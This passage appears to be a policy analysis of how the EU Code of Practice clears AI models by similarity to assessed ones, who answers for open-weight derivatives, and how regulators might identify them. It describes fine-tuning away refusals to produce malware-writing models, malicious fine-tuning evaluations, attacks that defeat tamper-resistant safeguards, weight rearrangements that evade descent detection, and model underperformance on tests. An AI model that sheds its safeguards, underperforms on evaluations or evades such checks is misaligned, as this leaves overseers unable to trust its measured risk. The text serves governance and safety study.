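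That assumption fits the way the Act defines systemic risk, though it sounds wrong given how little compute it takes to remove safeguards. The risk comes from a model's capabilities, and the Commission doesn't let a provider avoid the systemic-risk category by citing its safeguards. If the developer has assessed the model as though the safeguards were gone, a fine-tune that removes them adds no risk that the assessment didn't cover. But a threshold set at a third of the original compute would miss a fine-tune that uses little compute to add a new dangerous skill.

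## Can a model be cleared because it resembles one already assessed?

Comparing a new model with one already assessed could catch a fine-tune that uses little compute but adds a dangerous skill, because the comparison depends on what the new model can do, not on how much compute went into it. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* includes a test of this kind and calls a model that passes "similarly safe or safer". This test is the nearest thing in AI governance to "substantial equivalence" in medical device law.

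Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among the signatories, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signatories can show more simply that they comply with the Act, although following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

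The safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Before putting one on the market, a signatory must carry out a full assessment. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It must always analyse four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. The signatory sets out the results in a Model Report for the AI Office.

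### Many versions, one assessment

Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. For assessing risk, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that people use widely. A signatory can therefore cover dozens of versions with one assessment, but not by testing only the least risky ones. For comparisons between two models, "model" means a single version of each.

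Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points", which they choose and justify in a safety framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests that a developer might test after every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of training that follows the main run, and before giving the model new tools. The lighter tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. Depending on the results, the signatory may have to widen its assessment or repeat it in full.

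A signatory must also update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for accepting the risks. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing that change. The table applies these rules to made-up changes.

| Change to an assessed model | Likely duty under the Code |
|---|---|
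| A correction to how the model formats tables | None beyond routine monitoring |
| Further training that makes it much better at finding security flaws | New full assessment before release |
| The same weights, connected to a tool that lets the model run attacks on networks | New full assessment before release |
| No change, but outside researchers show that the original tests missed a serious ability | Updated report within a reasonable time |

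The third change involves no training, so the one-third compute threshold for outside modifiers would not cover it. The word "materially" is the weakness, because the company first judges whether a change is material, as a device manufacturer does when it decides whether to write a note to file.

Each Model Report must also describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, how future versions may differ and what new safeguards it intends to add. This resembles the first part of the FDA's change-control plan. But the description only has to be high-level and doesn't have to include pass marks, and the AI Office doesn't approve it. A company can't use it to release a material change without a new assessment.

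### The conditions for similarity

The comparison in Appendix 2 of the safety chapter starts with a "safe reference model", which plays the part of the predicate in device law. A signatory may treat a model as a safe reference for a particular risk if three conditions hold:

1. The model went on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the AI Office has received its Model Report.
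2. The signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the signatory's own models. It also assumes it for other models if the signatory has the weights and everything else it would need for a full assessment.
3. The signatory has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

A new model is then "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

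1. After identifying the new model's risks, the signatory foresees no materially different scenario in which the harm could occur.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference, for instance in design or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

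Signatories must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for uncertainty. They compare models separately for each risk, so a small new model might qualify on biological weapons risk but not on cyberattack risk.

### What a similar model can skip

For a risk on which the new model qualifies, the signatory doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give such evaluators free access afterwards, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. The Code doesn't specify whether the model must qualify on every risk for this last exemption, though it does for the next one.

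If the model qualifies on every risk the signatory has identified, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for its most capable models. Each update is based on a new full assessment, so the signatory avoids that assessment as well as the paperwork.

The signatory must still identify the new model's risks, run the benchmarks, watch for problems after release and report serious incidents. It must also give the AI Office a Model Report that explains why both models meet their conditions. It is less clear how much of its own testing the signatory can drop. METR's template allows "lighter-touch evaluations" for similar models, and the Code mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment. But the Code's specific exemptions concern outsiders, publication and updates, not a signatory's internal evaluations.

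The chapter also makes a much cruder comparison, which exempts signatories from the Code's security requirements for any model less capable than at least one open-weight model. Those requirements are meant to stop theft of the weights. The exemption makes some sense, because a thief could download the better model instead. However, the open-weight model doesn't have to be safe, and the exemption covers more models each time someone releases a stronger open-weight model.

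### The reasons for the clause

The main reason, given in the Code's preamble, is that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk and companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Campos (2025), who founded SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks, makes the same case with an example in *The EU Code of Practice*. Suppose Anthropic trains a large model, Opus, together with a medium one, Sonnet, and a small one, Haiku. If it can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, most of its effort should go into Opus.

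Clearing a model by resemblance could save a lot of time. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 working days for most evaluations. At 20 days per risk, one team evaluating the four compulsory risks in turn would need 80 working days for Opus and 240, about a working year, for all three models. Several teams could finish sooner, but there are few qualified evaluators, and evaluating Haiku would leave them less time for Opus.

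The experts who led the drafting also worried that the rules would cover too many models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers of the most advanced models. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk within a few years, and they asked the Commission to narrow the category. Until it does, the similarity clause reduces the burden on companies whose models are well behind the frontier, but only if they have a suitable reference model.

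Hugging Face, which develops open models, also welcomed the effort to avoid duplicating work for derived models in *EU AI Act*, its response to the March 2025 draft. But the clause will seldom help outsiders who modify models. A company that becomes the provider of a modified model could use the original as its reference only if it had all the information needed to assess the original in full, and the weights alone don't provide that.

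Campos's argument is strongest where the new model is weaker than the reference and its safeguards work as well as the reference's. Using the same safeguards doesn't guarantee that they will work equally well on both models. Taraghi and colleagues found that four models of similar size lost very different amounts of safety after the same kinds of fine-tuning, so a company would need to test Haiku's safeguards on Haiku itself.

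### How the test compares with 510(k)

| | 510(k) | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office |
| Possible references | Legally marketed devices, including competitors' | Models that the developer could fully assess, usually its own |
| Products older than the rules | Devices on sale before 28 May 1976 | Models on the market before 10 July 2025 |
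| Purpose | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| New technology | Allowed if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness | Allowed if it wouldn't foreseeably increase the risk materially |
| Performance | As safe and effective as a legally marketed device | No higher scores on relevant benchmarks |
| Result of passing | Permission to sell | Fewer duties |
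| If the reference later proves unsafe | Earlier clearances normally stand | Six months to find another reference or complete the assessment |

The biggest difference, shown in the first row, is that nobody clears a model under the Code. The developer decides that its model is similar and may release it without waiting for a reply. It normally has to send the Model Report by the day of release, but the AI Office can let it send the full version up to 15 working days later.

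The performance tests also create opposite incentives. A pump manufacturer wants to show that its new pump works at least as well as the old one, so it has good reason to test it thoroughly. An AI developer using the Code's clause wants to show that its new model is no better at dangerous tasks than the one already assessed, so it would benefit from careless testing that fails to bring out the model's abilities.

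This rule makes the exemption for old products less generous than the one Congress gave to devices. An improved pump can rely on a predicate from before 1976, but a model generally can't rely on a reference that it outperforms at dangerous tasks. Models from before July 2025 are therefore little use as references for the most capable new models. They will remain useful for small, cheap models that are only as capable as the best models of mid-2025.

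Models at that level may have been dangerous. The drafters' statement of July 2025 listed Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus among the most advanced models on the EU market. According to METR, Anthropic had decided as a precaution that the model might already have crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons, and had added matching safeguards. The model could serve as a reference without going through the Code's assessment, provided Anthropic had no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks were unacceptable.

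The Code is stricter than device law when a reference fails. The signatory has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on it or to complete the steps it had skipped. Six months is a long time for a dangerous model to stay in use, but other rules may apply sooner. The Code gives a serious incident involving a reference as an example of a reason to update the reports on similar models, and a signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary.

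### Whether comparisons can form a chain

Predicate creep can only happen if each product becomes the standard for the next. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring any reference model released since July 2025 to have completed the full assessment. If model B skipped outside evaluation because it resembled model A, B hasn't completed the full assessment, so model C must be compared with A.

One passage supports this reading. When a reference model loses its status, the signatory must complete all the parts of the "full" process that it skipped for the dependent model. The drafters evidently thought the dependent model had not completed that process.

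Other passages support the opposite reading. Measure 1.2 requires a full assessment before any model goes on the market, with no exception for similar ones. The exemption from outside evaluation is in Appendix 3, which defines the evaluations that the full assessment requires. A company could argue that B completed the process because it met every requirement that applied to it. The Code does not expressly bar a similarly safe model from becoming a reference.

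The first reading is better, because the second gives the word "full" little meaning. The AI Office should still settle the question, because the difference matters. Suppose model A solves 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, and a company treats gains of up to two points as minor. If every later model must be compared with A, none can qualify with a score above 42%, but if each can be compared with the one before, the fifth successor could reach 50%.

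Even under the first reading, a company can rely indefinitely on a model from before July 2025 that never had a full assessment. Every comparison would depend on the company's belief that the old model was safe, although the comparisons would not form a chain.

### Benchmarks and unknown differences

Short benchmarks give noisy results. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 200 biology questions correctly. A new model of equal ability could easily score five points higher or lower by chance. Now suppose the company used ten such benchmarks, with independent results, and the Code allowed no margin of error. An equally able model would have about one chance in 1,000 of scoring no higher than the reference on all ten. Some margin is therefore necessary, but it will also let through some models that really are more capable.

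The Code's safety margin should work the other way. For the company to be 95% confident that the new model's true score was no more than two points above the reference's, the new model would have to score about six points lower than the reference on the 200 questions. If the two models scored the same, the company would need about 3,200 questions for the same confidence. These figures treat the two results as independent, and comparing answers question by question could reduce the number of questions needed. The Code doesn't specify the size of either margin, so one company could require the six-point gap while another accepted a higher score as a negligible error.

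The drafters anticipated careless testing, so signatories must run these benchmarks under the same measure as their full evaluations. That measure calls for serious efforts to bring out a model's abilities and to detect deliberate underperformance. A quick benchmark probably can't meet that standard, since the Code suggests 20 working days for most evaluations.

A low ability score can also hide lost safeguards. Sushi-Coder, the programming model that Han and Takahashi tested, did much worse than its parent on knowledge and at refusing harmful requests. Comparing only their abilities would make Sushi-Coder look safer. It is far too small for the Code to cover, but the same thing could happen to a larger model.

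Only the third condition deals with this problem, and it refers to "known" differences. A company that hasn't tested the new model's safeguards may not know that they have weakened. The condition also covers any other reasonable grounds for concern, and published experiments make it hard to claim that nobody could foresee fine-tuning weakening a model's safeguards. But requiring the new model to do at least as well as the reference model on a direct test of its safeguards would leave much less room for dispute.

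### Who checks the comparison

Henry Papadatos's commentary *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) presents outside evaluation as the answer to a longstanding concern about companies "grading their own homework". The similarity clause removes that evaluation when the company itself judges its model similar enough to one already assessed. Papadatos also notes that companies decide which risks are acceptable, so the reference model's assessment also depends partly on the company's judgement.

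There is some evidence about how good those judgements are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that more companies were evaluating serious risks, but that the evaluations had weak validity and outside reviews were "far from independent". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 10% for third-party replication of its evaluations, because the framework mentioned only that the company might use outside evaluators.

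Signing the Code does not guarantee good safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Mistral, a signatory, came last, while Meta, which is not on the Commission's list of signatories, rose from sixth place to fourth. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, and its grades cover much more than risk assessment. They also predate the AI Office's enforcement powers, which began that August. Still, the gap between companies is a reason not to trust them all equally when they declare a model similar.

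The AI Office is the remaining check. It receives the company's justification and can ask for further documents, which it can use to challenge a comparison after release. The drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, partly because this work needs people who can judge technical evidence.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often companies use the clause. METR's template includes a section on similar models, but it describes a hypothetical developer, so it isn't evidence that any company has used the clause. A company that relies on the clause must explain why to the AI Office, but the clause can also exempt it from publishing even a summary. By contrast, Ardaugh and colleagues were able to trace a hip implant's predicates using the FDA's public records.

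## Who answers for open-weight derivatives?

The Code of Practice assumes that a developer can still restrict or withdraw a model whose risks turn out to be too high. Publishing the weights ends that control, because the developer can't recall copies others have downloaded. The developer also usually has no list of who downloaded the model, whereas a device manufacturer that discovers a fault can at least write to the hospitals that bought the product.

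A regulator that wanted to review each derivative would first have to find its maker. Many makers use pseudonyms and live abroad, where the regulator has no power to inspect or fine them. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who should answer for a derivative that no authority will examine.

### Upstream, downstream or the courts

Williams and colleagues compare three policies: imposing duties on upstream developers, imposing duties on downstream modifiers, and relying on liability law and voluntary guidance. Legislators could also combine these policies.

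Upstream developers are few and mostly well funded, and several already take some of the precautions that a law might require. Such a law could require them to test what modifiers might do to a model, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, and watch for forbidden changes. It could also require them to leave a safety margin, or "buffer", for the modifications they expect.

Vetting and monitoring work only while the model stays on the developer's servers, and even there they can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions, without triggering checks on the training data or the model's output. Developers also can't foresee every modification, and if the law covers only upstream developers, a regulator can't act against the person who made a dangerous one. A company could set up a subsidiary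 to do the training that the law forbids the parent to do. Upstream duties might also make developers too cautious and lead them to prohibit useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods to prove compliance.

With downstream duties, the regulator could act directly against whoever made the dangerous change, and honest modifiers would know their legal obligations. Aviation works this way. A company that wants to fit new wingtips to a certified airliner needs a supplemental type certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. But that company has a workshop and customers who will ask for the certificate, while someone who uploads an adapter from a laptop may have neither. Compliance costs also fall hardest on small firms, and modifiers may know too little about the base model to judge how their changes affect it.

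Liability law requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts can apply it to harms that no legislator foresaw, and it costs developers little unless someone is hurt. But the victim usually has to prove that a developer was careless and that this caused the harm, even though the developer holds most of the evidence. Voluntary guidance is quick to issue, and judges might use it to decide what reasonable care means, but someone who modifies a model maliciously would ignore it.

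A template bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make a frontier developer strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by its model, so victims wouldn't have to show a defect. The bill defines a "chain of development" that includes frontier developers who fine-tune, modify or release a model or its predecessor, and makes them jointly and severally liable.

Suppose one company trains a model, a second fine-tunes it and goes bankrupt, and the model then causes $2 billion of damage. A court finds the first company 20% responsible and the second 80%. Under joint and several liability, the victims could collect the full $2 billion from the first company, which could not recover the second company's $1.6 billion share. This rule would give upstream developers a strong reason to think about modification before releasing a model, but also a strong reason not to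 publish weights at all.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance to upstream developers and modifiers now. They say any law on upstream developers should require them to consider in their risk assessments how others might modify the model. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models and regulate modifiers only if they find enough of it. In 2025 they found verifiable cases of such harm "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification.

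That order makes sense for everyday harms, where a regulator can learn from early cases, but it is much riskier for rare catastrophes. American officials had to wait for deaths to accumulate before listing each fentanyl analogue. A single misused model could do more damage than any of those drugs before anyone had evidence that it was dangerous.

### A narrow duty for modifiers

Williams and colleagues also sketch a duty that would not apply to most modifiers. It would apply only if the base model is itself regulated and the modifier either has intentionally or knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or has another reason to believe that the risk may have become unacceptable. For example, the upstream developer may have warned against the change, the model may have become much better at tasks used in high-risk fields, or the modification may have used a great deal of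 compute.

The paper suggests starting with a very high compute threshold, perhaps 10% of the one that brings upstream models into the law. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so this would be 10^24 FLOP. For a base model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's one-third test sets a threshold about 17 times higher.

A modifier covered by the duty would register with the authority and describe the model, the changes and the intended use. It would then have to show either that the changes don't make the risk unacceptable or that it has dealt with the risk, for instance by adding safeguards or restricting who can use the model. The table applies the sketch to made-up changes.

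| Change to a regulated open-weight model | Would the duty apply? |
|---|---|
| A volunteer deliberately removes its refusals | Yes, however little compute this takes |
| A school-app company weakens its safeguards without knowing | No, unless it has another reason to suspect a serious risk |
| A laboratory trains it to be much better at finding security flaws | Probably, because of the new ability |
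| A university uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to teach it Finnish | Possibly, because of the compute |
| A volunteer removes refusals from a model that its developer has shown to be safe without them | Perhaps not, under a suggested exemption |

This duty fits the fine-tuning experiments better than a compute threshold alone does. Like the Supreme Court's decision in *McFadden*, it also protects people who didn't know what they had done. But it would be hard to enforce, because the volunteer in the first row has little reason to register and the authority may never learn the volunteer's name. The duty would probably be most useful as grounds for telling a hosting site to remove an unregistered derivative.

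The exemption in the last row is in a footnote, but it is important because one assessment of a model without its safeguards could cover thousands of derivatives whose only change is that they refuse fewer requests.

### Testing the whole family before release

To make such an assessment, the developer acts as a determined attacker would. It trains a copy of the model to stop refusing, trains that copy further in a dangerous subject, gives it tools and measures what it can do. If the copy's capabilities stay below the level the developer considers dangerous, modifiers with less money and skill probably can't reach that level either.

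Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on hacking challenges. In both subjects, the fine-tuned model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of risk. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but not a substantial advance. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

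The comparison with o3 measures the model against a level of danger that OpenAI had already defined, while the comparison with other open-weight models measures only how much danger the release would add. If every developer relied on comparisons with other open-weight models, each could publish a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and the permitted level of danger would rise, as it can through predicate creep in device law.

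Outsiders have since tested other models in a similar way. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model that works with DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution. After its release, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested this precaution by fine-tuning a version of Evo 2 on such viruses (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*). The model regained some of the missing ability but remained weak at a harder task.

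A worst-case test can estimate how dangerous a model could become in the subjects tested, given the data, tools and training methods of the time. A half-hearted test could underestimate the danger, which would benefit a developer that wants to publish the model. This is a good reason to have outsiders review the method or run the test themselves.

Even an honest estimate goes out of date. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques for improving models after their original training, such as better prompting and the use of tools. Most of the techniques studied improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. If a developer finds that its model would need the equivalent of ten times more training compute to become dangerous, a new technique worth a twentyfold increase would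 take it past that limit. The developer could then add safeguards to a closed model, but with an open one it could only warn people.

Like a change-control plan, the test also misses dangers that nobody thought to list.

### Making models resist modification

Developers could rely less on such estimates if harmful fine-tuning were difficult. One approach is to simulate attacks during training, so that the model's safeguards survive later attempts to remove them. Early results looked promising, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested two such methods in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Small changes to the attack, in some cases just shuffling the attacker's training examples, defeated the protection. A real attacker would try several settings, so a defence offers little security if it survives only the attacks its developers tried.

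In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead filtered material related to biological weapons out of the text before training 6.9-billion-parameter models on it. The models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

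That is the best result so far for this kind of defence, but the attack was cheap. Training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula in the Commission's guidelines. That is about seven hours on one H100 at the speed the Commission assumes, or $14 at $2 an hour. An attacker with a few thousand dollars could train for much longer. Collecting enough specialised text would probably be harder than paying for the training.

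The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could supply much of what the filter had removed. Filtering is also better at limiting what a model knows than at preventing bad conduct, because a model doesn't need rare facts to start insulting people or to stop refusing requests.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argue for combining technical safeguards with new standards and preparing society better for misuse. This is a realistic view of what resistance can do at present. It makes an attack harder, which deters some people and gives society more time to prepare, but no published method would justify skipping the worst-case test.

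### Hosts, licences, clouds and buyers

If nobody can recall a model, regulators can still try to influence the companies that distribute or run it. A hosting site can remove a file within minutes, but users can upload it elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. The news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face by July.

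Hosts could be more useful as record keepers. EU food law requires each business to know who supplied a product and which business received it, so that inspectors can trace contamination in both directions. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI regulators could borrow this idea and require anyone who modifies a model to record the original model and what they changed. Hosts could require this record for uploads, which would help with the missing and conflicting metadata that researchers have found on Hugging Face, but they couldn't record who downloaded a file from elsewhere.

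A licence can forbid harmful uses or modifications, but to enforce it the developer has to discover a breach and be able to sue. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at institutes linked to the army, had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called the project unauthorised, but the researchers already had the weights. Many other open-weight models have licences with almost no restrictions on use.

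Cloud companies have more control over the largest models. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, and needs at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so most users will rent the hardware or pay someone else to run it. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, accordingly suggests dealing with misuse through firms that provide access to models.

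These firms handle a lot of traffic. In 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, the largest service that directs requests to different models, according to an article in Lawfare. Checks at this level would affect many users at once without requiring anyone to review each derivative. But they would miss small models run on home computers, and criminals could choose a provider in a country without such rules. The United States proposed in 2024 to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train powerful models, but the rule never took effect. By early 2026 Congress was showing more interest in restricting foreigners' remote access to advanced chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

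Large buyers can refuse a model that doesn't meet their conditions. The Record's article "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" reported that in November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended keeping Chinese open-weight models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the companies using such models, and warned that removing the models later would take years. They also want the government to support American open models.

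A purchasing rule like this avoids the problem of anonymous modifiers, because the contractor is known and wants to be paid. The rule still has to define a derivative. An American company might fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen, rename it and sell it to a federal agency. A rule based on the seller's nationality would allow the sale, while one based on the model's ancestry would forbid it, even if the fine-tuned model had passed every safety test.

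### Export rules

American export rules have been of little use against open weights because they generally don't cover published information. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public, including Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, according to *The Open Weight Paradox*. In May 2025 the department announced it would rescind the rule.

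On 12 June 2026 the department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). The government later removed the controls, as the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations notes in *Open or Closed*.

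The directive did make the models unavailable, because Anthropic ran them on servers it controlled. The following month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes that model as within one generation of American frontier models. American export law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights.

Khawam concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. For an American open-weight model, the clearest one is just before publication. But an article in Just Security argues that controls at that point would force developers to check each recipient's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse within the United States.

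### The SAFE AI Act draft

On 2 December 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act (SAFE AI Act). Under the draft, as described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

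The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Neither Hashim and colleagues nor the sponsors' November announcement outlining the bill addresses who is liable after someone else fine-tunes the model. That depends on whether a fine-tuned copy still counts as the original developer's model. If it does, a company that publishes weights could be liable for the behaviour of thousands of versions it has never seen. If it doesn't, liability would pass to the modifier, who may be anonymous or unable to pay.

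The word "unintended" fits an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems while trying to complete a harmless task. It fits less well when a criminal uses an uncensored derivative to attack a hospital, because the criminal intended the attack. Liability limited to unintended actions might therefore miss the misuse that most worries people about open weights. The Future of Life Institute's template bill covers later versions more directly because its chain of development expressly includes fine-tuning.

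For open-weight models, the power to block a release could matter more than liability, because governments can use it while the developer still has the only copy. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a blog essay, argues that each rule should target whoever controls the relevant decision, and that governments should block a release only when other rules couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but would still require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

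The bill's sponsors present it as a check on companies that now write their own rules. In her office's announcement, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself" and calls the proposal a floor that states may exceed. Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and an outside check on companies' work. Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of three serious federal bills on frontier AI, but consider its timetable its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Any open-weight model released in the meantime would remain in circulation after the new tests began.

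## What could a class-based or tiered rule for models use to draw its lines?

A government that wants hosting sites to remove dangerous model derivatives, or contractors to avoid them, has to define which files it means. Generic scheduling defines a class of drugs by chemical structure, and the fentanyl definition has four properties that a good marker for models would also need. A chemist can check a molecule against it before making anything. It predicts harm fairly well, since most of the members that scientists have tested are opioids. It is hard to evade, because a chemist has to find a new core structure, as happened with nitazenes. It gives fair notice, because anyone who understands it can work out what is illegal.

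Regulators could try five markers for AI models: descent from a named base model, the compute used to modify the model, the kind of training data, measured capability, and purpose. None of them passes all four tests as well as chemical structure does for fentanyls.

### A base model and five versions

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 21 trillion tokens. The training took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula in the European Commission's guidelines. Other people then make five versions of it.

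| Version | What its maker did | Compute added (FLOP) | What thorough tests would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Rounded the weights to four bits | Almost none | Behaves almost exactly like the base model |
| Medical fine-tune | Trained it on 50 million tokens of doctors' notes | 1.2 × 10^20 | Better at medicine, with slightly fewer refusals |
| Uncensored version | Trained it on 1 million tokens of answers to requests the base model refuses | 2.4 × 10^18 | Writes malware for anyone who asks |
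| Merge | Averaged the medical and uncensored versions, 60% to 40% | Almost none | Writes malware about half the time |
| Biology version | Trained it on 2 billion tokens of virology papers | 4.8 × 10^21 | Can help design a pathogen, which the base model can't |

An ideal rule would cover the uncensored version, the merge and the biology version, and ignore the other two.

### Descent

Descent, meaning which earlier model a model was built from, is the closest match to chemical structure because an inspector can look for it in the model's file. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design.

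Inspectors need a way to test a model's descent because uploaders' declarations are often missing. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a finding that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent. They built a free tool that compares a suspect model with a library of 37 base models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes on a laptop. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the weights number by number. It also compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, along with two other statistical signals. It then calculates a probability of descent, reporting a match at 0.9 or above and calling anything from 0.5 to 0.9 suggestive but inconclusive.

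Bin Adil and Aamir tested it on 13 models whose parentage the original developers had documented, and on 107 pairs of unrelated models. It identified the right parent all 13 times and made no false matches. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66.

These results are excellent, but the test was small. At 95% confidence, no errors in 107 pairs is consistent with a false-match rate of up to 2.8%, and 13 successes out of 13 is consistent with a tool that misses up to a fifth of descendants. If a regulator checked 2,500 new models a day against one banned base model, a 2.8% false-match rate would mean about 70 wrong accusations daily. The real rate may be far lower, but this evidence is too weak to justify prosecution until a much larger test confirms it.

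Other methods support the general finding. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) separated descendants from unrelated models without error on small benchmarks, even when the descendants had been compressed or pruned (had parts removed). Its method also correctly sorted ten public models into three relatives of Llama 2 and seven unrelated ones. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) calculates how likely two unrelated models would be to match so closely by chance. The match remained statistically significant for a Llama 2 descendant trained on a further 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of the original training budget. The Commission treats a modified model as new at one third, so a model can legally count as new while still being recognisable as a descendant.

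Merges are harder, but Bin Adil and Aamir can often work out which models were merged and in what proportions. Averaging two models' weights also averages the samples that their tool reads, so it can calculate which mixture of parents best reproduces the merged model's samples. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. An inspector could use the tool to show that the merge in the example is about 40% uncensored version, but only if the right parents are on the list of candidates the inspector gives it.

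Some changes defeat these methods. Distillation, for example, leaves no trace in the weights. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, which its makers built by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers. An older measure of matching weights almost completely fails after pruning, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), though the newer method in that paper works well after fine-tuning. Deliberately rearranging a model's weights can defeat three of the tool's four comparisons without changing how the model behaves.

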